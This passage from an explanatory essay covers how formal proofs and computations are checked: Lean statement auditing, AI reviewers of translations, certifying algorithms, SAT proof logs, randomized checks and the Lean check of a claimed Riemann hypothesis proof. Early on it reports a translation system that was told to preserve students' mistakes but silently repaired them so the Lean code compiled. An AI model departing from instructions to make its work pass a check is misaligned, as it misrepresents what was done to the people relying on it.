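and argues that both factors are non-negative. Putting $x = 0$ shows that this is wrong, since $p(0) = 1$ while the right-hand side is $-1$. The correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and the model used that one. Its Lean proof compiled. The claim is true, as Lean confirmed, but the argument that the user had submitted is still wrong.

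The usual procedure encourages such repairs. A model revises its code until Lean accepts some proof of the statement, whether or not that proof follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated students' proofs one step at a time, and experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning, including mistakes, but some mistakes wouldn't compile, and the system corrected them.

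The larger case is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which establishes that solutions can break down in finite time. The paper contains an estimate for a function $N^{-1}F$, obtained from another function $F$ by undoing a derivative in a fixed direction. To control the first $m$ derivatives of the result, the paper needs $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

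The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about $F$ and reaches the same kind of conclusion. The difference comes from the method. Both arguments break $F$ into waves, each labeled by a pair of whole numbers $k$. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about $|k|$, while four extra derivatives shrink it by a factor of about $|k|^4$. That leaves terms of size $1/|k|^3$, which have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof instead sums terms of size $1/|k|^4$, which requires a fifth derivative.

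Because of this mismatch, Lean hasn't checked the estimate as written. The mismatch doesn't indicate a mistake in the paper, since the paper's sum does converge. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in a bound involving the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They conclude that the written proof still needs the same peer review as any other, but they do not claim it contains an error. The mismatches hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they do matter to a mathematician who wants to use the $m+4$ estimate in another proof or learn the method from the paper.

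### Auditing a statement

Someone auditing the statement doesn't need to read the proof. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, a bizarre or pointless intermediate lemma can't make the main theorem false. The auditor only needs to read the main statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on until reaching code that people already trust.

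Isolating a theorem's statement and everything needed to express it can greatly reduce the amount of material to check. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project on a theorem about breaking functions into waves. The team put the main statements and everything needed to express them into one file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project. A tool called comparator confirms that the theorem proved elsewhere in the project is the one in that file. The check on the Riemann hypothesis was simpler in this respect because Mathlib already contained a statement to compare with.

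Next, someone has to unfold the definitions. For a theorem in quantum complexity theory, *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports an audit that traced every definition down to Lean's most basic ones, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions. In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an expert compare each statement with its source, checking the order of "for every" and "there is", the assumptions (including implicit ones), the conclusion, and the kinds of object covered. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) lists typical failures: Lean statements that cover only part of a theorem or add assumptions. In one case, the code proves seven separate theorems, for $n = 1$ to $7$, where the textbook's theorem covers every $n$.

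Checkers should test a statement as well as read it. Trying $a = b = c = 0$ with $n = 3$ exposes the false Fermat theorem at once. Extreme cases also catch slips in published mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a theorem stating that a positive quantity is at most some multiple of $\log \ell$. When $\ell = 1$ the logarithm is 0 and the inequality fails, so the theorem needs the unstated assumption that $\ell \ge 2$. Checkers should also look for an interesting example that meets all the assumptions. In the gambler's case, this search would have shown that there are none.

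If a problem asks for a single value but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the Lean statement can't be right. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this mechanical test to flag 225 statements. Two judges agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 were faithful, but they changed their minds about all 17 after being told that Lean had accepted two answers. The test misses any faulty statement with only one provable answer.

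Finally, someone who didn't write the code should read the statement. In *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate AI reviewer compares the target theorem, its prose version and the Lean code before any proving starts, and it can't edit what it reviews. The best reader may be whoever wrote the original paper, since they know what the theorem was supposed to mean. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a display for this reader that lists each assumption in the Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper and marks those the paper leaves unstated, so the reader can confirm them without reading a Lean proof.

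### How often people and models catch a mismatch

Even careful experts miss many errors. Browning and colleagues, including Buzzard, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal and reviewed every statement by hand. They then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for errors. The models found mistakes in the translations of 11 papers, and missing assumptions in 7 of the papers themselves. The team confirmed the findings and fixed the statements before release. By the time they wrote, outside groups had produced accepted proofs of 40 of the 50, and nobody had reported another error.

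Translation has improved quickly. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested systems on 227 statements from university textbooks, using two older models to judge whether the translations preserved the meaning. For an agent built on GPT-5.2, 87.2 percent of the translations compiled, but only 57.7 percent both compiled and passed the judges. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors. The judges also rejected a total of 54 compiling translations from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a further review attributed only four of those rejections to translation errors. In another sample, any two human reviewers agreed on between 76 and 91 percent of cases.

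But textbook statements are short and mostly use standard definitions. Qiu and colleagues built a harder test from 18 Lean projects, where the meaning of a theorem may depend on definitions in many files. It has 197 cases, 110 of them with a mismatch. The most common kind of mismatch, found in 48 cases, concerned when the theorem applies. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of six models, was right 83 percent of the time. Answering "mismatch" every time would have scored 56 percent. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers, and a person decided the cases it was unsure of, so the scores partly measure agreement between models.

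The wording of the request changed which errors GPT-6.1 Sol made. With a plain instruction, it missed about 19 percent of the mismatches, and 12 percent of the mismatches it reported were false. A more structured instruction reduced the misses to 7 percent but raised the share of false reports to 28 percent. The model could also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In one case it was right that there was a mismatch, but it relied on a false claim about algebra and dismissed the actual mismatch.

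Two systems with similar overall accuracy can differ in how often they wrongly approve a result. Venturim and colleagues had two models compare 98 definitions and theorems with the corresponding Lean code, and both systems classified about 92 percent correctly. But when the system using Gemini 3.8 Flash reported that the code fully covered an item, it was wrong 17.9 percent of the time. The system using GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, though it recognized only about half of the fully covered items. Only seven items were fully covered, so the exact rates could easily change with a larger sample.

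Model reviewers are also likely to overlook the mistakes that model translators make. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for meaning. Meta's paper reported that 56 percent of the statements in one book had been translated, but Jack McCarthy, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, examined that book and couldn't find a translated statement without a fatal error. Wang and colleagues used models only to decide what to look at first and left the verdict to a human expert, because a model reviewer may approve the same subtle shift in meaning that a model author introduced. Even a model reviewer that raises many false alarms can save people work, because a reported mismatch is usually much easier to confirm than to find. A model's approval is much less useful, and Venturim and colleagues recommend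 that a person confirm any report of full coverage before relying on it.

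## Asking the program for a certificate

Once people agree on what the claim is, they can ask the program that answers it to make the check easy. A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate $w$ with every output $y$. If $W$ is the test that the checker applies to these and the input $x$, whoever designed the algorithm has to prove that

$$W(x,y,w) \text{ passes} \implies y \text{ is a correct output for } x.$$

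This has to hold for every possible $w$, including one that a faulty or hostile program made up. The user has to understand this proof but, as McConnell and colleagues point out, doesn't need to know why a certificate always exists, which is often much harder to prove.

### Two small certificates

The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions show that 21 divides both numbers ($1071 = 51 \cdot 21$ and $462 = 22 \cdot 21$), but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. The certificate does:

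$$21 = 7 \cdot 462 - 3 \cdot 1071$$

Any number that divides both 462 and 1071 also divides the right-hand side. It therefore divides 21 and can't be larger than 21.

The checker needs both the divisions and the equation. A faulty program that answered 7 would pass the divisions, but it couldn't supply the equation, because adding and subtracting multiples of 462 and 1071 always gives a multiple of 21. A program that answered 42 could supply $42 = 14 \cdot 462 - 6 \cdot 1071$, but 42 doesn't divide 1071.

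Producing the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Euclid's algorithm finds the divisor by taking remainders: $1071 = 2 \cdot 462 + 147$, then $462 = 3 \cdot 147 + 21$, then $147 = 7 \cdot 21$. The second equation gives $21 = 462 - 3 \cdot 147$, and replacing 147 with $1071 - 2 \cdot 462$ gives the certificate.

The second example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. The problem is to decide whether the points can be colored red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. If they can, the coloring is the certificate. If not, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed path with an odd number of lines. An odd cycle rules out such a coloring because the colors would have to alternate along the path, so the starting point would have to be both red and blue.

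Suppose five points A, B, C, D and E form a ring. The program colors A red, its neighbors B and E blue, and then C and D red, but a line joins C and D. The program has recorded that C got its color from B, D from E, and both B and E from A. Following these links from C and D back to A, and adding the line between C and D, gives a cycle of five lines.

### The planarity test in LEDA

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began building LEDA, a library of algorithms, in 1989. In 1991 they added a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The method came from a well-known paper and was correct, and they tried their program on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. It took them some days to find the bug.

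The program already supplied a way to draw the graph when it answered "planar", but it gave no evidence when it answered "non-planar", so users had to trust that answer. Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check.

For non-planar graphs, they used Kazimierz Kuratowski's theorem that every such graph contains one of two small graphs, possibly with extra points along the lines. The program now shows where. One of the two is $K_5$, which has five points and a line between every pair. The user only has to understand why $K_5$ can't be drawn without crossings. By Euler's formula, a connected drawing with $n$ points, $m$ lines and no crossings divides the paper into $f$ regions, counting the outside, where $n + f = m + 2$. With $n = 5$ and $m = 10$, there would be 7 regions. But each region touches at least three lines and each line touches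 at most two regions, so there can be at most $2 \cdot 10 / 3$ regions, which rounds down to 6.

Their first certifying version, in 1994, was much slower on large graphs, and it took them some time to find one whose running time again grew in proportion to the graph's size. They later made certificates a design rule for the library. The checkers are short. The planarity module has about 900 lines of code and its checkers have 130, while the module for the pairing problem described earlier has 280 and its checker has 26.

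Mehlhorn and Näher at first assumed the checkers were too simple to get wrong, but the pairing checker turned out to be faulty. Alkassar and colleagues therefore proved that a fixed version was correct, using one tool for the program code and the proof assistant Isabelle for the mathematics. When that checker accepts a pairing, there is a formal proof that no larger pairing exists.

A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, so a bug in a certifying program can only leave the user without an answer, and the user will know it. The program may crash, run forever, or return something the checker rejects, such as a right answer with a garbled certificate.

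However, the guarantee may hold only if the input is what the user thinks it is. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly comparing it with the middle entry of the remaining part. To certify that 9 is missing, the program points to two neighboring entries, one below 9 and one above. On the unsorted list 9, 2, 5, 12, the search ends between 5 and 12, and the certificate passes even though 9 is the first entry. Checking that a list is sorted requires reading all of it, which takes far longer than the search.

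### Proving that no better answer exists

A bakery has 10 places in the oven and 18 eggs. A loaf takes one place and one egg and earns 3 dollars, while a cake takes one place and three eggs and earns 5. A program recommends 6 loaves and 4 cakes, which use all the places and eggs and earn 38 dollars. Is that the best the bakery can do?

With $x$ loaves and $y$ cakes, the limits are $x + y \le 10$ and $x + 3y \le 18$. The certificate consists of two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second:

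$$2(x+y) + (x+3y) = 3x + 5y \le 2 \cdot 10 + 18 = 38$$

The left side is now the bakery's earnings, so no plan can earn more than 38 dollars. The checker confirms that the plan stays within the limits and that the multipliers aren't negative, then does this sum.

This is an instance of *linear programming duality*. A linear program asks for the largest value of an expression like $3x + 5y$ under limits like these. Finding the best multipliers is a second linear program, called the dual. If both have solutions, their best values are equal, so suitable multipliers always exist. That theorem is hard to prove, but the baker doesn't need it. Most solvers use rounded arithmetic, so their answers are approximate. In a remedy described by McConnell and colleagues, the checker uses the solver's output only to learn which limits are tight, then recomputes the plan and the multipliers in exact fractions.

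Equations that contradict each other have similar certificates. The old version of Mathematica that accepted both $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ could have subtracted one equation from the other and reported $0 = 1$.

For harder problems, a program can divide the possibilities into cases and give a bound for each. In the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, one case might contain all the trips that use a certain road and another the trips that don't. If the bounds rule out a shorter trip in every case, the trip the program found is the shortest. Researchers have certified a trip through 85,900 cities this way.

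### The proof logs of SAT solvers

A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy them all. Each condition, called a clause, requires at least one of several variables to have the value specified for it. If the solver finds values that satisfy every clause, those values are the certificate. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) reports that a solver unexpectedly found a counterexample in the theory of fair division, and that the researchers could check it with short programs of their own.

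If no values work, the solver can write a log of its deductions. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) gives an example with six clauses, shown here with the variables renamed $p$, $q$ and $r$. Lines 1 to 6 are the input and the rest are the log.

| Line | Clause | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ or $q$ or $r$ | input |
| 2 | $p$ or $q$ or not $r$ | input |
| 3 | $p$ or not $q$ | input |
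| 4 | not $p$ or $q$ | input |
| 5 | not $p$ or not $q$ or $r$ | input |
| 6 | not $p$ or not $q$ or not $r$ | input |
| 7 | $p$ or $q$ | 1, 2 |
| 8 | $p$ | 7, 3 |
| 9 | not $p$ or not $q$ | 5, 6 |
| 10 | not $p$ | 9, 4 |
| 11 | contradiction | 8, 10 |

To check line 7, the checker sets $p$ and $q$ to false. Line 1 then makes $r$ true and line 2 makes it false, so $p$ and $q$ cannot both be false. The checker handles all the other lines the same way.

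Older logs listed only the clauses, so the checker had to search for the lines each one followed from. The LRAT format, introduced in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), adds the third column. This made it practical to use formally verified checkers, programs proved in a proof assistant to accept only valid logs. The annual SAT solver competition has required logs for years, according to *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026).

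The logs can be enormous. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) settled a century-old question about coloring the numbers from 1 to $n$ so that $a + b = c$ never holds for three numbers of the same color ($a$ and $b$ may be equal). With two colors, the limit is 4. If 1 is red, 2 has to be blue because $1 + 1 = 2$. Then 4 has to be red because $2 + 2 = 4$, and 3 has to be blue because $1 + 3 = 4$. That leaves no color for 5, because $1 + 4 = 5$ and $2 + 3 = 5$. With five colors, the limit is 160. A computer can find a coloring of the first 160 numbers in less than a minute, and anyone can check it. The log showing that no coloring of 161 exists takes up more than two million gigabytes.

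Solving that problem took about 14 CPU years (a CPU year is one processor running for a year), and checking the log took about 36. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a similar result for another coloring problem, about numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The check took longer than the search but was still worth doing, because solvers are large programs full of clever shortcuts, and a second run of the same solver could repeat the same mistake. Checking now takes less computation relative to solving than it did then. In Szeider's largest complete case, every two-coloring of the numbers from 1 to 312 contains either 3 evenly spaced numbers of the first color or 18 of the second.

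| Problem | Size of log | Solving, CPU days | Checking, CPU days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2=c^2$ (*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*) | 389 terabytes | 508 | 2,608, plus 871 to prepare the log |
| $a+b=c$ (Heule) | over 2,000 terabytes | about 5,100 | about 13,100 |
| Evenly spaced numbers (Szeider) | 26 terabytes | 169 | 45 |

Few people can store such logs, and some of the logs no longer exist. The log for the problem about squares could be rebuilt from a 68-gigabyte archive, but Szeider found that the link to the archive had stopped working by August 2026. A team that proved a theorem about hexagons among 30 points had kept none of its logs. A reader without the log has to repeat the computation or trust the people who ran the checker.

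Szeider's tool at least makes repeating it easier, because it checks the log as the solver writes it and stores nothing. He used it on the hexagon problem, whose logs came to 174 terabytes, and every part passed. An earlier version of the tool had a flaw that prevents Lean from soundly combining the parts, so he doesn't claim to have proved the whole theorem. He also damaged the files for a smaller problem in ten ways and the stream in three, and Lean never produced a theorem from them.

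A valid log shows that the clauses have no solution, but not that they describe the original problem. Heule gave his solver extra clauses so that it wouldn't have to try all 120 ways of swapping the five colors. A mistake in those clauses could have ruled out real solutions, so he produced a separate proof that they contained no such mistake. Szeider goes further in most of his examples and proves in Lean that the clauses express the original problem.

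Readers should also look for steps that nobody has checked. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), the search adds clauses and logs them as trusted, so the checker accepts them without proof. *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)* (2026) rests on 296,081 sets of clauses. Two solvers each found that none has a solution, but Lean checks only other parts of the argument and takes the solvers' result as a premise. Matching results from two solvers are good evidence, but a checked log would be better.

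### Checks that need no certificate

Al-Khwarizmi's check on multiplication, now called casting out nines, can be done without help from whoever did the multiplying. It replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeatedly, until one digit remains. Both factors of $2^{67}-1$ that Cole presented in 1903 reduce to 1, so $2^{67}-1$ should too, and it does. But the check misses any error that is a multiple of 9, such as the error from swapping two digits.

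Taking digit sums amounts to finding the remainder after division by 9. A checker can instead divide by a randomly chosen prime. A wrong product will pass only if the prime divides its difference from the true product, which is unlikely because that difference has a limited number of prime factors. For numbers of up to 1,024 binary digits, McConnell and colleagues' bound implies that with a random prime below $2^{53}$, the check will miss an error with probability at most one in a million. The producer can't tailor a wrong answer to pass the check without knowing the prime.

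Blum and Kannan's checkers, defined earlier, are designed for ordinary programs that return no certificates. A checker can call the program again on other inputs. To test an addition program, it could ask for $x + y$, then choose a random $r$ and have the program compute $x + r$, $y - r$, and the sum of those two results. A program whose answers were always one too high would give $x+y+1$ the first time and $x+y+3$ the second. A program that always returned 0 would pass this test, so the checker needs other tests as well.

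In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast check for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of running a neural network. Suppose a program claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. Call the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The checker picks a vector $v$ of random zeros and ones and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$, without computing $AB$.

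| $v$ | $A(Bv)$ | $Cv$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | passes |
| $(1,0)$ | $(19,43)$ | $(19,43)$ | passes |
| $(0,1)$ | $(22,50)$ | $(22,51)$ | caught |
| $(1,1)$ | $(41,93)$ | $(41,94)$ | caught |

The error is in the second column of $C$, so the checker catches it whenever the second entry of $v$ is 1, which happens half the time. A correct product always passes, and the chance of catching a wrong one is at least half, whatever its size. This is because, for any wrong entry of $C$, changing the entry of $v$ that multiplies it from 0 to 1 while keeping the rest of $v$ fixed changes the difference between the two sides, so the difference can't be zero for both values.

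Twenty independent trials accept a wrong product with probability at most $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes $1{,}000^3$, or a billion, multiplications. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3 million multiplications, so twenty trials take 60 million, about a seventeenth as many. If the checker instead works with remainders modulo a large prime and draws the entries of $v$ from the whole range of remainders, a single trial errs with probability at most one divided by the prime (*Maverick*, 2026).

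The producer must commit to $C$ before learning $v$, because someone who knew that $v$ would be $(1,0)$ could put anything in the second column of $C$. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to a product supplied by a language model, therefore fixes all three matrices before the review begins.

Counting multiplications can underestimate how long the test takes, because graphics processors are much more efficient at multiplying two large matrices than at multiplying a matrix by one vector at a time. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured a simple version of the test and found that on small matrices it took 2 to 29 times as long as the multiplication it checked. On matrices with more than 16,000 rows, it added 3 to 12 percent to the running time. Testing several vectors together reduced this overhead.

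### Proofs that a computation took place

A checker can learn more by asking questions that each depend on a random choice. This kind of exchange is called an *interactive proof*. The checker has little computing power, while the prover answering it may have unlimited power and may give false answers. Many such proofs use the *sum-check protocol*. Suppose the prover claims that $g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy$ adds up to 11 over the four ways of setting $x$ and $y$ to 0 or 1.

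1. The prover sends $s(x) = 7x + 2$, which should equal $g(x,0) + g(x,1)$. The checker confirms that $s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 9 = 11$, picks a random number, say 5, and computes $s(5) = 37$.
2. The prover sends $t(y) = 15y + 11$, which should equal $g(5,y)$. The checker confirms that $t(0) + t(1) = 11 + 26 = 37$, picks another random number, say 4, and computes $t(4) = 71$.
3. The checker computes $g(5,4) = 1 + 10 + 60 = 71$ directly, and accepts.

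A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a different $s(x)$ in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false line almost certainly differs from the true one at the checker's random number. The prover then has to defend another false claim, which the direct computation at the end will almost certainly expose. Real versions do the arithmetic modulo a large prime. With four terms, adding them directly is faster, but with 40 variables there are about a trillion terms and only 40 rounds.

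A *succinct proof* replaces the conversation with one short message that anyone can check later. The prover derives the "random" numbers from everything sent so far, using a cryptographic hash, which is a kind of fingerprint. Soundness then also depends on the hash being hard to manipulate, since a prover can privately try many messages to get convenient numbers. Some of these proofs also hide the underlying data. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes a company that wants to prove its SAT solver's answer is correct without publishing the log, which could reveal how the solver works.

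The same methods can check a neural network that runs on someone else's computer. A customer who pays for a large model may worry that the provider will substitute a cheaper one. The provider can publish a fingerprint of the model's weights, then prove that applying those weights to the customer's input gives the output the customer received. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) uses the sum-check protocol for the matrix products in such a proof.

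Proving every step takes a lot of computing, so *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which covers models with up to 70 billion weights, lets an auditor ask for proofs of only some parts. This makes falsification easier to miss. If a provider falsified one part out of 80 and the auditor sampled 10 at random, the auditor would have a one in eight chance of catching it. Proofs of every part would show that the whole calculation is consistent, but not how much computing the provider did.

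Even a complete proof doesn't show that the model's answer is true. If the model wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the proof confirms only that the model gave that answer to that question. It protects the customer from a dishonest provider but not from a mistaken model. The record of a program's run, mentioned earlier as a useless certificate, also doesn't show that the program's output is correct.

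Neural networks usually run on rounded numbers, so an honest provider's result can fail an exact test. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) therefore accepts small differences, with a tolerance based on honest runs, but a dishonest provider could hide small changes within that tolerance. Freivalds tests also save little computation when a model writes one token at a time. Much of the work is then multiplying a matrix by a single vector, and *Maverick* points out that a fresh test takes about as much computation as the multiplication.

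### What certificates cost, and where none are known

Producing a certificate can slow a program down. McConnell and colleagues put the slowdown for planarity testing at a factor of 2 to 10. In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025), writing logs increased the SAT-based solver's running time by 14 to 29 percent on average, depending on the method. The slowdown can also grow with the size of the input. As of 2010, ordinary programs could test, in time proportional to a graph's size, whether the graph would stay connected after losing any two points, but the best certifying method took time proportional to the square of the number of points. McConnell and colleagues suggest using a slower certifying method like this on small inputs, or using it to test the faster ordinary program.

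"Certifying Algorithms" proves that every deterministic program that accepts all inputs can be made certifying with little extra running time. The certificate consists of the program's code, a formal proof that the code is correct, and a record of the run. The paper acknowledges that this isn't practical, since people mostly want certificates when they have no such proof. The method may become more useful now that AI models write long formal proofs, but somebody still has to check those proofs.

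Some of their colleagues suggested counting only certificates that are short in the sense used to define NP. The authors refused because this would exclude problems like SAT, where long certificates have been very useful. A satisfiable set of clauses always has a short certificate, but no known kind of certificate is short for every unsatisfiable set. If one existed, every problem in NP would have short certificates for "no" as well as "yes", which most specialists doubt.

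Games are harder still. The obvious way to certify that White can force a win from some chess position is to list a reply to every move Black could make, then to every move Black could make after that, and so on, but the list soon becomes too long to write down. A chess program can recommend a strong move in a second, but for most positions it can't give a weaker player a way to confirm that the move is best.

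## Checking a formal proof that nobody has read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, posted a four-page note on the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that he began by saying he believed that he and Claude had discovered a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, without a paper.

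Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all of them are wrong. The same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months going through it. Within hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in the draft, and he added a note to his post. Alpöge's proof would have filled over 250 times as many pages, but by the next afternoon the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared full confidence in it.

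They could do so because nobody has to understand a Lean proof to check it. On Xena, eight days before the release, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

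Buzzard thinks Lean code is valuable evidence once somebody has run the tests. He was answering people who take the existence of Lean code as settling the matter, and others who point to recent kernel bugs and conclude that it settles very little.

### Is the statement right?

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number $s$. When the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, the function is an infinite sum:

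$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

The sum does not converge for other values of $s$, but there is a standard way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part ½. If true, his conjecture would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

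Here is Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, line by line:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | Give this name to the following statement, without claiming that it is true |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number $s$, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if $\zeta(s) = 0$, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and $s$ is not one of $-2, -4, -6, \dots$, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and $s$ is not 1, |
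| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of $s$ is ½. |

The definition avoids the traps described earlier. Writing $n+1$ makes the list of trivial zeros start at $-2$, even though Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Because of the fifth line, the arbitrary value that Mathlib gives the zeta function at 1 doesn't matter. Lean interprets `1 / 2` as one half, rather than rounding it down to 0, because `s.re` is a real number.

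The remaining term, `riemannZeta`, has a longer definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that developed this theory in Mathlib and stated the Riemann hypothesis. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have hindered that proof. The statement was also in Mathlib well before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have written it to fit his proof.

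Alpöge's code proves four more theorems, which don't have this history. They include a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function with an extra multiplier on each term. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release supplies its own statements about these functions, and examines what would happen if a clause changed. In two of them, it matters that an inequality is strict. For example, keeping only the odd terms of the zeta function gives

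$$1 + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} + \cdots = \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^s}\right)\zeta(s)$$

The factor in brackets is zero whenever $2^s = 1$, which happens at infinitely many points with real part 0. So a statement that covered real parts of 0 or more, instead of only those above 0, would be false. Since the kernel accepted a proof, the statements can't contain an error that makes them false, though they could still contain one that makes them easier to prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis itself.

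### Does the code compile?

The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of his checks on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. He also found that his copies of 8,700 files from Mathlib and the libraries it depends on matched the official ones byte for byte. Without this comparison, someone who carefully read the official definition of the hypothesis could still have missed a change to the definition in his copy of Mathlib.

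*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint statement of the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and exported the same raw proof file. Michael Rubinstein, one of those who checked the code, reports the same result from computers at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Compiling a stranger's code carries some risk, because Lean code can run programs. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he did so on his own machine, in a sandbox that walled the code off from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

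### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile without proving its theorem. Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and it lets them declare new axioms, which it accepts without proof. A Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and a `sorry` would show up in that list. For all five of Alpöge's theorems, Sutherland found only the three standard axioms:

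- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member from any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they treat 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock as the same position on a clock face.

Mathlib uses the same three throughout, so someone who accepts ordinary results in Mathlib has already accepted them.

The statement on the screen can also be misleading. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which a file redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication, so Lean accepts $1 + 0 = 0$. The kernel is correct, since 1 times 0 is 0, but several official tools display the false equation without any warning.

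The comparator tool deals with this. Somebody first writes a challenge file, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then compares that statement with the theorem in the submitted code. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the submission proves the statement in the challenge, that it uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

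For the Riemann hypothesis, the exported challenge is 351 megabytes and the exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. On the evening of the release, comparator had matched the statements but was still running the kernels. A separately written program, the compare mode of a checker called con-leche, had matched all five by then. According to the next day's joint statement, both tools had confirmed the match for the Riemann hypothesis.

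### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The best defense against a faulty kernel is to run other kernels. Sutherland's log gives these results as of 22:05 UTC on November 20:

| Checker | Run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, one module at a time | Finished about 18:17 | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda, a separately written kernel | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | Accepted the full export |
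| con-leche, a kernel with a proof of its own correctness | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations |
| lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean | Finished about 21:55 | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| Lean's kernel, on the full export | Still running, on one thread | No verdict yet |

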